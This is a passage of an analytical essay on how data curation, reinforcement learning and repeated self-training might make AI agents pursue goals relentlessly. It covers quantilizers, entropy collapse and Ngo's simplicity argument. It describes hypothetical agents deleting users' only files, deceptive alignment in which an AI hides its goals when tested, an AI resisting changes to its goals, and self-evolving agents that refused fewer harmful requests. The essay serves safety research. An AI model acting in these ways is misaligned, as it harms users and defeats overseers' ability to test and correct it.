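In this example, curation could only spread a behaviour that was already there, but it can produce new behaviour when the learner fills in gaps in its data. The model from earlier suggests top tax rates that form a bell curve around 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the pickers' reward rises by 0.2 for every point of tax, each round of curation multiplies the curve by $e^{0.2x}$, where $x$ is the tax rate in points. This moves the curve up by 5 points and leaves its width unchanged. After 11 rounds the suggestions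 centre on 95%, with the same spread, and therefore the same entropy, as at the start. Each new model's suggestions form a bell curve, so they include some rates higher than any in its training data, and the pickers can choose those in the next round.

Stricter selection doesn't get as far. If developers keep only the highest tenth of the suggestions each time and fit a new bell curve to those, the average rises to 49% in the first round, but the standard deviation falls to about 2 points. The steps keep shrinking, and the model ends up always suggesting about 55%. So gentle selection produces a varied model with extreme opinions here, and harsh selection a uniform model with fairly moderate ones. (Neither has shown any sign of wanting higher taxes.)

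### Real data as a brake

Ferbach and colleagues also studied developers who mix curated outputs with real data in every round. The average reward still ends up higher than in the real data, but the model stays within a fixed distance of them, provided that curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of each training set. If their share is $g$, the same assumptions imply that no output can ever become more than

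$$\frac{1-g}{1-gK}$$

times as common as it is in the real data. With four candidates per pick and 20% curated outputs, the limit is a factor of four, so a behaviour that makes up 1% of the real data can never exceed 4%.

There is no such guarantee for a very large $K$, although real data still help. Suppose the real data contain the four behaviours in their starting proportions. The share of finishing by any means then settles at about 44% if real data make up half of every training set, and just below 3% if they make up nine tenths.

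Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, using a classifier's output as the reward. When they rewarded pictures for looking like aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. They then rewarded pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the classes became more and more unequal. When two thirds of the training data were real, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

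The confidence experiment is the more relevant of the two for AI values, since hardly anyone would reward relentlessness on purpose. A scoring model that favours complete, confident reports of success might still reward it by accident, if relentless agents produce more of those reports.

### Quantilizers

Some researchers have proposed deliberately choosing rare, high-scoring actions, but only up to a limit. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described such an agent in a 2016 workshop paper and called it a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top 10%, 1%, or some other fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Taylor was worried about goals that leave out something people care about. For example, an agent might try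 to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash.

Choosing from the top fraction $q$ makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the ordinary distribution. With the four behaviours, a quantilizer with $q$ = 10% finishes at any cost 10% of the time. If each such run does $1,000 of damage and the other behaviours do none, expected damage rises from $10 to $100 per task, which is the tenfold limit. A quantilizer with $q$ = 1% finishes at any cost every time.

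The forum discussion *explained simply quantilizers* describes taking the best of $N$ samples as a simple approximation of a quantilizer. It adds that no other method does better than a quantilizer if all we know about the true costs is that their average under the ordinary distribution is bounded.

One round of curation has a similar guarantee, because picking from $K$ candidates makes an output at most $K$ times as common. But the next round starts from the new model instead of the original distribution, so the limits multiply. Five rounds of picking from four candidates could in principle raise expected harm by a factor of 1,024. Mixing in enough real data prevents this compounding. If curated outputs make up 20% of the training data, the factor never exceeds four, however many rounds there are.

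If a quantilizer's distribution of ordinary actions comes from a model that has already lost its rare outputs, the quantilizer has fewer strange and dangerous actions to choose from, and also fewer unusually good ones. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games and wherever ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Curators who disagree or change their minds

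The results so far assume one fixed reward, but real curators want different things. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a loop with two reward functions, where each pick uses the first with probability $q$ and the second otherwise. If the two rewards favour clearly different outputs and all other outputs keep becoming less likely, the model keeps producing both favourites, in proportions close to $q$ and $1-q$, instead of settling on one.

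Each group's favourite outputs end up with a share of the probability close to its reward's share of the picks. How close depends on how much each reward also favours the other group's outputs. If the first reward decides 70% of the picks, and each reward boosts the other group's outputs by up to a tenth as much as its own, the first group's favourites end up with between 67% and 78% of the probability.

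Disagreement among the people choosing the data therefore protects against uniform output, but not necessarily against intense goal pursuit. Suppose a tenth of the picks come from people who choose only outputs in which the model finishes its task whatever the consequences, and everyone else strongly prefers outputs in which it asks first. By this result, about a tenth of the model's behaviour will show intense pursuit, ten times the original share.

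Preferences can also shift as people get used to what models produce. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users' tastes drift towards the features of the model's average output. With no other data, any output can become the permanent winner if it starts with a large enough lead and tastes are already close to it. Users grow to like a behaviour once it is common, which makes it harder to dislodge. Early leads therefore matter much more than in the loop with a fixed reward, where a behaviour that starts at 1% can overtake everything else. Adding enough reference data leaves only one possible outcome, whatever the starting point.

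*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers hostile curation, in which a company pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. The rival's model still improves by its real users' standards if the saboteurs' preferences are positively correlated with theirs. If the correlation is negative, the model is no longer guaranteed to improve, even with real data mixed in. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) examines how even well-meant curation can backfire when several models train on each other's outputs.

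Curators can also have seen only a narrow range of cases. A hospital that checks synthetic patient records against its own patients will tend to reject accurate records of diseases it rarely sees. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* proves, for bell curves, that repeatedly keeping the outputs nearest a local target pulls the average to that target and shrinks the spread towards zero. This happens even if developers keep all their earlier data, which would prevent collapse if they weren't selecting outputs this way. The spread shrinks quickly at first, then very slowly.

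### Selecting text for what comes later

A relentless agent has to keep working toward the same result over many steps. Drift soon destroys long sequences, but Riis proves that choosing which generated data to keep can preserve them, depending on what people select for.

Riis's agents predict each word from a short stretch of the preceding text, but they can also look several words ahead before choosing. If they publish whatever they generate, which Riis calls descriptive publication, the shared body of text drifts towards a state where looking ahead is useless. An agent with a short memory and no lookahead would produce the same text, because nothing in it depends on longer stretches.

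Normative publication selects text by a standard, such as whether a proof is correct. If meeting the standard requires structure that a short-memory agent can't produce by itself, the text keeps that structure indefinitely. Riis measures this structure as the gap, in bits, between the real text and what the short-memory agent would write. With $L$ words of lookahead and a vocabulary of $s$ words, the gap is at most $L \log_2 s$. In a small example with a five-word vocabulary and two steps of lookahead, the maximum is 4.64 bits. Over 40 generations, the gap fell to almost nothing under descriptive publication but settled at a positive value under normative publication.

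If this carries over to neural networks, selection for results is a more likely source of sustained goal pursuit than drift, because it can preserve the long-range structure that pursuing a goal requires. The theorem concerns much simpler models, and Riis doesn't claim that modern language models work like them. Long-range structure also doesn't have to be a goal, since a correct proof has plenty of it. Riis also warns that filtering usually keeps the finished proof and discards the failed attempts, which makes it easier to imitate proofs and harder to learn how to find them.

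### Entropy in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does something close to curation, but continuously. A model tries a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in such training and that performance levels off as it runs out. If $H$ is the entropy, performance $R$ follows the formula

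$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. $e^H$ is the effective number of options, as long as the entropy uses natural logarithms. It can't fall below 1, which it reaches when the model has no uncertainty left, so performance can't rise above $b - a$.

The formula describes training in which nobody intervenes to keep entropy up, so it doesn't show that a model has to become predictable to do well. verl's *Recipe* (2025), documentation for a training library, reports that entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in ordinary training when Cui and colleagues limited the updates that reduce it most. Average scores on mathematics tests rose by 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points for one with 32 billion.

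Rewarding an action that is already likely lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it, which is why entropy rose at first in the four-behaviour example. In practice, the likely answers are often the good ones, so entropy usually falls. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how training then concentrates on solutions that were already likely and neglects other correct ones. The model gets the right answer on its first attempt more often, but it may become less likely to find it at least once in many attempts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that rewarded tokens are the main cause of the fall in entropy, and that the variety of the training data affects it.

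Some of the loss of variety in a model's outputs can come from rounding error. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds the model's outputs to a 16-bit format, which on average makes a token's probability appear to have grown more than it has. As a result, a safety limit on the size of updates takes effect too early when training raises a rare token's probability and too late when training lowers it.

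In agents that use tools, entropy doesn't always stay low. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models on simulated household chores and online shopping. Entropy fell while the models learned the required format for their actions, then shot up, subsided and shot up again. They attribute the surges to successful and failed runs that look very similar inside the model, so that training against the failures also makes the successes less likely. During the surges, the models repeated sentences and picked product features that weren't on the page.

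Other agents do lose variety. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. *Long-MDR* (2026) distinguishes healthy convergence, in which entropy falls because the agent has found something that works, from collapse, in which entropy falls while the reward has stalled below what the agent could achieve. A collapsed research agent can keep running nearly identical searches for a long time, using up its tool calls. An observer might mistake this repetition for obsession with the question, although an agent that badly wanted the answer would try a different search.

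### An optimised output and an optimising agent

A process can maximise a reward without producing anything that tries to maximise it. Breeders who kept the woolliest sheep for generations got very woolly sheep that have no interest in wool. Breeders who kept the best herding dogs got dogs that want to herd, because herding requires responding to sheep as they move. With no sheep around, a good sheepdog may herd ducks or children.

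The curation theorems describe the effect of the process that selects the data. After $t$ rounds, the output probabilities look like those of an agent that cares about the reward and has a rationality parameter of $t$, apart from the weight each output had at the start. But a model that had only learned which outputs are common in its training data would produce the same probabilities, and the theorems assume that the model learns exactly this. The probabilities therefore don't show that the model wants the reward, just as generating a picture of an aeroplane doesn't show that a model wants aeroplanes.

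*Reward is not the optimization target*, a forum post, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning methods like those used on language models. Reward changes a model during training by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and the trained model doesn't have to value reward. The post counts a model as a reward optimiser only if it would rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. Few experiments in this area give a model that choice.

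Training could also strengthen a goal, so this doesn't show that trained models lack goals. Suppose developers curate records of an agent paying bills, and in the best records the agent retries whenever a payment fails. One model might learn to press the button again after an error message, and another might learn to get the bill paid. Both behave identically on the training data. Now suppose a payment goes through but the website shows an error. The first model pays twice, while the second, if it is competent, checks the account. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later, depending on what motivated it.

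### When curation would favour relentless agents

Selection is most likely to produce a relentless agent when developers select whole records of action, as the sheepdog breeders did. The situations also have to vary enough that no fixed routine succeeds in all of them, because otherwise a habit scores just as well as a goal and the data give the model no reason to learn one rather than the other. (A learner might still favour one of them because it is simpler, which is a separate matter.)

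Relentless runs must also score higher than moderate ones, and they may not, even when the scoring ignores costs. In the four-behaviour example, finishing at any cost won because it earned 3 points while stopping at good enough earned 1. If the scoring model had given 1 point for any acceptable result, finishing at any cost would have tied with the other two behaviours that earn a point, and its share would never have risen above 1.2%.

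Pass-or-fail scoring is no longer harmless when tasks are hard enough that moderate effort passes less often than relentless effort. Suppose developers keep only successful runs, and relentless runs succeed 60% of the time while all others succeed 20% of the time. Each round of selection then triples the ratio of relentless runs to the rest, so a 1% share grows to 21% in three rounds.

Li and colleagues describe rewards of this kind, which depend on whether the agent's actions have the right format and whether its final answer is correct, with nothing subtracted for money, time or side effects. This is a normal way to train agents, and it meets most of the conditions above. In their experiments it produced repetition and invented product features, though a simulated shop gives an agent few chances to sacrifice anything that matters.

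Models might also generalise too broadly from such records. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that language models learn to simulate many characters from their original training text and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a model that trains on thousands of records of doing whatever it takes to finish may learn that this is the assistant's character, and act the same way in situations the records don't cover. The disposition it learns would include exchange rates that no curator saw or chose.

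Penalising damage changes the outcome of the four-behaviour example. If the scoring model subtracts 2.5 points for the damage done by finishing at any cost, that behaviour scores 0.5 instead of 3, and its share after three rounds is about 0.3%. The break-even penalty is 2 points. With a smaller penalty, relentless behaviour still takes over, but more slowly, so a developer who notices the damage but sets the penalty below 2 points gets the same model a few rounds later.

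## Whether a learning bias towards simplicity makes goals extreme

When several rules fit the examples, a model trained on another model's output will tend to learn the rule that is simplest for it. If goals without limits are simpler than goals with limits, repeating this training could make models relentless even if nobody rewarded relentlessness. There is good evidence that learning biases grow over generations in language, but the argument that the same would happen to goals is much more speculative.

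### How a mild preference can decide the outcome

Researchers who study the evolution of language call this process iterated learning. A learner sees some examples, infers a rule that could have produced them, and uses that rule to produce examples for the next learner. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes what happens to the rules over a long chain of learners. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each rule before seeing any examples. It then multiplies each rule's prior by the probability that the rule would have produced the examples it saw, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

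Suppose the examples show an agent managing a stock, and the learners consider only two rules, "always add more" and "add until the stock is full". Before seeing any examples, they give the first rule a 60% probability and the second 40%, because the first is shorter. In half the examples the stock is low, and the agent would add to it under either rule. In the other half the stock is full, and the agent would add to it only under the first rule. One action in twenty is a mistake, and each learner sees a single example.

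If the stock was low, the learner still gives "always add more" a probability of 60%. If the stock was full and the agent stopped, the probability falls to 7%, and if the agent added more anyway, it rises to 97%.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that if every learner chooses a rule at random according to these probabilities, the chance that a late learner follows a given rule converges to that rule's prior. So 60% of late learners will always add more, whatever the first agent did, because the first agent's behaviour enters the chain only once, while the prior influences every learner. Under neutral drift, by contrast, a rule's chances depend only on its starting share.

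If learners instead pick the single likeliest rule, the mild preference almost settles the matter. A learner whose predecessor always adds more will switch to the moderate rule only after seeing that agent stop at a full stock by mistake, which happens 2.5% of the time. A learner whose predecessor follows the moderate rule will switch to "always add more" if the example comes from a low stock or shows a mistake at a full one, which happens 52.5% of the time. In the long run, the share of learners who always add more is

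$$\frac{0.525}{0.525 + 0.025} \approx 95\%$$

A prior of 51% would give the same 95%. But if the learners leaned slightly the other way, 95% of them would stop when the stock was full. The chain exaggerates whatever bias the learners have and does not itself favour relentlessness.

It also works much more slowly when learners see more evidence. When each learner sees ten examples, about 85% of learners always add more in the long run, and the moderate rule lasts nearly 100 generations on average before a learner abandons it, compared with about two generations when each learner sees one example.

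It isn't clear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret the usual way of training neural networks as picking the most likely rule, which is equivalent to finding the shortest description in a suitable code. But they show that learners who average their predictions over all the rules produce the same data in the long run as learners who draw a rule at random. A language model that spreads its probability over many continuations seems closer to these learners.

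The prior covers everything that makes a rule easy to learn, whether innate or acquired from experience with other kinds of data. If developers restart from the same pretrained network in every generation, its prior includes whatever it learned from human text, including many descriptions of people stopping when they have enough.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains like this to estimate GPT-4's priors. For example, they gave it a man's age, asked how long he would live, picked a new age at random below that answer, and asked again. After 12 rounds, its answers resembled those of people in similar experiments. When they asked about a coin, starting with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, most chains ended with a coin that nearly always landed on the same side. Neutral drift could explain this without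 a bias towards extremes, because each round showed GPT-4 only ten flips, and a learner that simply repeated the proportion it had just seen would end up there too.

### Biases that grow in language models

Even a weak bias can produce a nearly universal pattern. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of ten small neural networks each. The networks learned words slightly more easily if, like "most", the words support a certain kind of inference (if most dogs bark loudly, most dogs bark). Over the generations, their vocabulary came to consist of such words. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a universal feature of language isn't evidence of a strong bias in the people who learn it.

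*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to language models. It predicts that after enough generations all the probability will go to one rule, generally the one with the highest prior among those that pass whatever filter the developers use. That would be a more complete takeover than in the stock example.

In Ren and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral had to infer which of five objects turn on a light. Each model wrote new examples based on the rule it had inferred, and the next round started from those examples. The entropy over the 243 possible rules fell almost to zero. The researchers then planted a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a remark to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. The true rule left the screen's role undetermined. When the other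 evidence was weak, five of six versions of the prompt led to near certainty that the screen doesn't turn on the light.

A filter didn't remove this bias when the biased rule could pass it. In a further test, two rules explained all eight of the original examples, and only one of those rules had the screen off. With no filter, the final rules from one version of GPT-3.5 explained an average of 4.8 of the eight examples, and 70% of the rules had the screen off. When a program checked every proposed rule against the original examples, the final rules explained an average of 7.7 examples, and 80% had the screen off. Filtering an agent's records by whether it finished the task could also leave a bias in place, since a relentless agent and a moderate one might both pass.

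These experiments passed the examples on through prompts and did not retrain the models. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters over ten generations, starting each generation from the original pretrained model. Each generation produced 50,000 passages.

They mainly measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, as "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" do. For Llama 2, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made no real difference. When they kept the 70% that a larger model rated best for answering questions, consistency and summarising, the score was 0.48 at the end. Guo and colleagues conclude that simplification makes language more orderly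 at first but destroys its structure unless something also requires the text to communicate.

Other results fit a bias towards simple rules more directly. The share of regular verb forms in English rose from 62% to 87%, and by the third generation the models were writing "wringed" instead of "wrung". Guo and colleagues also started some chains from artificially regular text, and these ended with a score of 0.33, close to the 0.31 of the ordinary chains. They take this as a sign that both were converging to the models' prior. But the ordinary chains' score was still falling steeply, from 0.38 in the seventh generation to 0.31 in the tenth, so the similarity is weak evidence that both kinds of chain would settle at the same score.

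All of these studies measure grammar, wording or beliefs about simple facts rather than goals, and none tested what a model would give up to get something. If anything, the unfiltered chains lost the kind of structure that a long-term plan would need.

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) studies political slant, which is closer to values. When GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was repeatedly trained on its own output, it continued sentences about politics with an increasingly right-wing slant. This happened even with methods that reduced model collapse, and different sets of neurons appeared to be responsible for the slant and the collapse. A bias can therefore grow without much loss of variety, but writing with a political slant isn't the same as pursuing a goal.

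### Ngo's argument about goals

In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument that a bias towards simplicity would shape an AI's goals as well. He was reconstructing an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who has long warned that an AI might fill the universe with "squiggles", tiny patterns of matter that mean nothing to humans.

The first of the argument's three premises is that intelligence compresses representations. Being intelligent largely means finding patterns, and someone who recognises a cat in a photograph no longer has to remember every pixel. Ngo argues that as AIs become superintelligent, they will be under strong pressure to represent everything more compactly.

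The second premise is that the simplest goals add up value over many small parts and have a very broad scope. An agent can score each part separately, without considering how the parts interact. A broad scope can also be easier to define than a narrow one. "Make squiggles in this room" needs a definition of a room, including its edge cases, whereas a physics-based boundary, such as everything a signal from here could ever reach, is cleaner.

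The third premise is that this compression continues as AIs become more intelligent, so their goals drift towards making as many squiggles as possible. Such a goal can never be fully met, as with the linear utility function in the two-goods example. Ngo originally wrote that the simplest goals would be unbounded, but changed this to "broadly-scoped" after the mathematician Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate standard conditions of rationality.

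Ngo's human example is utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. Some utilitarians think many things make a life go well, others count only satisfied preferences, and others count only pleasure. Each version is simpler than the one before and leaves out more of what people care about. The pleasure-only version has led some of its supporters to imagine filling the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Ngo named this process in an earlier post, *Value systematization*. In it, an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for an AI to acquire far-reaching goals that would give it a reason to take over.

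Ngo doesn't claim to endorse the squiggle argument, or that Yudkowsky would, and calls arguments about which goals are simplest inherently vague and speculative. A follow-up post considerably weakens the first premise by pointing out that heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. No chemist could work by deriving all of chemistry from particle physics, though this is possible in theory, and even a superintelligence would save time by storing the chemistry too. Ngo therefore suggests that intelligent minds become more systematic, organising their knowledge under a few principles. In Ngo's example, a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution understands the animals better but still remembers all the old facts about them. By the same logic, an AI could keep all its goals while organising them under a few principles.

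The follow-up also considers whether goals would compress as much as beliefs, since goals, unlike beliefs, don't have to match the world. Ngo replies that goals and beliefs are hard to separate, and that an agent with many conflicting goals needs some principle for settling the conflicts. Ngo is more sympathetic to the objection that an AI wouldn't want its goals to change, because the change would be bad for its current goals. It might even accept being less capable to keep them, however intelligent it became.

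A commenter objected that describing a goal more simply doesn't make the goal itself simpler. Suppose an AI's goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers up to ten, and it then learns the concept of an even number. It can now describe its goal more briefly, but it will accept the same numbers as before. Ngo replied that a change in understanding can sometimes change the goal too. Someone who wants to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that the earth is round has to want something else, perhaps going into space or reaching one of the poles. This example supports Ngo's point that goals can change, but reaching a pole is a limited goal, so it doesn't show that the new goal will be a bigger one.

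### Simple goals with limits

"Keep the room at 20 degrees" is a very simple goal, and a cheap thermostat can achieve it without sacrificing much else. Ngo would presumably answer that the word "room" hides a lot of complexity. But the length of a description depends on the language, and for a model that has read billions of sentences about rooms, a room is probably a simpler concept than everything a signal could ever reach. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, but for goals as short as these, that amount could easily exceed the difference in length between their descriptions.

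Adding a limit to a goal also makes its description only slightly longer. Specifying a whole number from 1 to 32 takes five bits. If every extra bit halves a rule's prior, a learner initially considers the version without the limit 32 times as likely. In the stock example, each time the learner sees the agent stop at a full stock, the odds shift by a factor of 19 towards the limited rule, so two such observations are enough to overcome the initial 32-to-1 odds.

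A goal can have both properties in Ngo's second premise and still have a limit. The goal "Keep every room at 20 degrees" adds up over rooms and applies everywhere, but it gives an agent no reason to heat any room above 20 degrees.

Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that it doesn't matter whether the squiggles are small or simple. They could be giant mechanical clocks, and it wouldn't be shocking if AIs ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is that the results would be worthless even to someone very broad-minded about what is valuable. Yudkowsky expects small objects mainly because an AI that scores one point per object can score more by making each object as small as the goal allows. When asked, Yudkowsky guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on squiggles, but thought this estimate could be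 wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

The simplicity argument could therefore be completely wrong without affecting Yudkowsky's main worry. An AI could pursue a complicated and worthless goal just as intensely as a simple one.

### Whether generated data would simplify goals

Ngo's argument is about AIs that become more intelligent, and it doesn't depend on generated data. In the experiments on repeated training, models that learned only from generated text usually got worse, so these experiments lacked the pressure behind the first premise.

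Repeated training could simplify a goal step by step only if each model's slightly simpler goal affected its output, so that the next model could learn it and simplify it further. The goal would then be subject to the same influences as grammar. Fresh human data and good filters could limit the simplification, and developers could see the change in the model's behaviour if they looked at the right situations.

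Ngo also describes how goals could become extreme while behaviour stays the same. An AI with far-reaching goals might realise that it is in training and behave as its developers want, because earning their trust will help it later. This is called deceptive alignment. Such an AI would behave well whatever those goals were, so training would no longer favour good goals over bad ones. But training methods often include some pressure towards simpler networks, which could keep simplifying the goals until they resembled squiggle-making. In the stock example, this would be like the two rules agreeing in every case, so a learner that picks the most likely rule would always choose the shorter one.

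Generated data would add little to this process. If two goals lead to identical text, the next model can't learn from the text which goal produced it, unless the text carries some other trace. When every generation restarts from the same pretrained network, the tenth generation is no more likely to have the simpler goal than the first. If developers instead continue training one network, its goals could keep getting simpler, but that could also happen with human text.

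The AI in this story also has far-reaching goals from the start. An AI that only wants this room to be at 20 degrees today has no use for its developers' trust next year, so its behaviour would still depend on its goal, and training could still correct it. Deceptive alignment might explain how an already far-reaching goal becomes simpler and stranger, but it doesn't explain how a limited goal becomes far-reaching.

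If an AI's goals changed in this way, its output entropy in training would stay the same, and so would its score on MEG or any other measure of its behaviour there. The difference would appear only in unfamiliar situations. Ngo makes this point about utilitarians, who behave like everyone else on most days but can give startling answers to thought experiments. A deceptive AI would have a reason to hide such answers whenever it recognised a test, so researchers would need either a situation it mistook for a real opportunity or some way to identify its goals from its internal workings.

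## Whether losing rare behaviour can remove restraint on a goal

Tail loss could make a model more relentless if the rare behaviour it removes had kept a goal in check. This is the strongest argument that lost data alone, without any reward for relentlessness, could produce intense goal pursuit. Several experiments have found that models refuse less often after learning from their own outputs or experience, but none shows a model sacrificing more for a goal because examples of restraint were missing.

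### How restraint could go missing

Suppose an AI agent frees up disk space on office computers. In almost every run, it deletes temporary files and old downloads until there is enough room. In one run in 10,000, the only files left are someone's only copies of their work, and the agent stops and asks. Developers then train a new model on 5,000 of its runs. The chance that none of those runs includes such a case is

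$$(1 - 0.0001)^{5000} \approx 61\%$$

The developers would need about 46,000 runs for a 99% chance of including at least one.

Tracking output entropy probably wouldn't reveal the loss. The agent stops to ask in one run in 10,000, so whether it does so contributes about 0.0015 bits. But only that run shows how much of other people's work the agent would give up for a few more gigabytes.

We can't use neutral drift to predict what the new model will do in that situation, because the model's data contain no frequencies to copy. It has to generalise. It might extend its main drive and delete the work, do something generic such as reporting that the job is finished, or fail and keep trying to empty the same folder. Only deleting the work would look like more intense pursuit, and even that could come from a habit of deleting whatever is there.

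If the new model deletes the work, later rounds could make the change permanent. The next time the situation comes up in generated data, the example will show deletion, and the following model will learn from it. Over ten generations of 5,000 runs each, the chance that every training set includes the situation is about 1 in 11,000.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) formalise this argument in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. They compare a model's output distribution with an ideal one that reflects human standards of safety. If a rare kind of safe output is missing from a training set, nothing in the training directly maintains its probability. They assume that if all similar outputs are missing too, its probability will shrink on average. The lost probability can go to unsafe outputs or to other safe outputs that were already more common. In the second case the model's output has only become narrower,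 but their measure still counts this as a loss of safety because the model has moved away from the ideal distribution.

They conclude that a society of self-improving agents can't stay safe without outside input, which is stronger than what they prove. Their argument depends mostly on the assumption about shrinking probability. They also prove that such a system can't gain information about human standards, but their proof allows it to keep all the information it started with. Some of their examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, look more like the generic outcome than like relentlessness. For example, when a user urged AIs to overthrow humanity, one bot replied several times with the same compliment about "insightful architecture".

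### What would have to be true

Tail loss can remove restraint on a goal only if the goal is already common in the data, because losing rare behaviour can't create a goal. Records of agents at work meet this condition, since nearly all of them show an agent trying to achieve something. But most also show the agent stopping once it succeeds. The disk-cleaning agent stops once it has freed enough space in almost every run, so a sample of 5,000 runs contains thousands of examples of stopping. Tail loss could remove the agent's reluctance to delete someone's work, but it is much less likely to make the agent keep freeing space after it has enough.

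Restraint also has to be rare, and whether it is depends on whether we count all restraint together or each situation separately. Suppose 1,000 different situations call for stopping, and each makes up 1 in 10,000 runs. Together they account for a tenth of all runs, so a sample of 5,000 runs would contain about 500 examples of restraint but miss about 607 of the 1,000 situations. A learner trained on the other 393 might well pick up a general rule about stopping when in doubt. The argument is stronger if restraint is rare even when all kinds are counted together, or if the missing situations are unlike the ones that remain.

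Counting examples of restraint could also mislead developers. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies a small generator trained for six generations on a mix of real and generated examples, with a rare category that starts at 5%. That category can stay the same size or even grow while its typical members disappear, because distorted examples of common categories drift into it. Similarly, an agent might stop as often as before, but over trivial matters such as file names.

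The learner must then extend the goal into the gap, which is the least certain step. Starting each generation from a base model trained on human text may restore the restraint, much as it restored rare words in Le's experiments. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports evidence that base models contain working circuits for refusal before any safety training, and that these circuits change gradually during that training.

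Starting each new model from a base model doesn't guarantee restraint. A base model can have the mechanisms for refusing harmful requests without refusing them reliably, and refusing a harmful request is different from stopping halfway through a useful task. Restarting also only prevents losses from building up over generations. If one round of training is enough to weaken restraint, each new model will still lose some of it.

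Finally, the model has to remain competent enough to pursue the goal. This is unlikely late in a collapse, since a model that writes about jackrabbits in an article on church towers won't be able to navigate an office network. It is quite plausible in the first few generations, because a model can lose rare examples without getting noticeably worse at its usual work. However, the sampling that removes rare examples of restraint also removes rare examples of persistence, such as finding a way into a locked folder. An agent that has lost both might not ask for permission to open the folder, but it might not know how to get in either.

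Developers who suspect this problem can also fix it with little effort by writing a few hundred examples of restraint and adding them to every training set. The argument is most worrying for situations nobody thought of.

### Fewer refusals after self-training

Researchers knew that refusals were fragile before they studied models that train themselves. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, could weaken a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that this kind of fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that produces refusals, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but can be recovered.

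In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for similar effects in systems that improve themselves. In one method, called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Every model trained on data it had generated became less safe on the tests, and in a run of 200 training steps the share of safe answers trended steadily downwards. The generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A further round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

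The lost-restraint argument predicts this result, since coding exercises hardly ever call for a refusal. But Absolute Zero also rewards successful solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of missing examples from the effect of selection. The tests also measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, not what they would sacrifice to finish a task. The study's results for an agent that operates a computer come a little closer to measuring that. After self-training, the agent clicked on phishing websites, which it had avoided before. It had become less cautious, but this may reflect carelessness rather than determination to finish the task.

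Agents can come to refuse less often without retraining. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise strategies from its earlier tasks and read those summaries before new ones. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because in a quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded. When the researchers prompted the agent to treat the summaries as references rather than rules, it refused 66.9% of requests.

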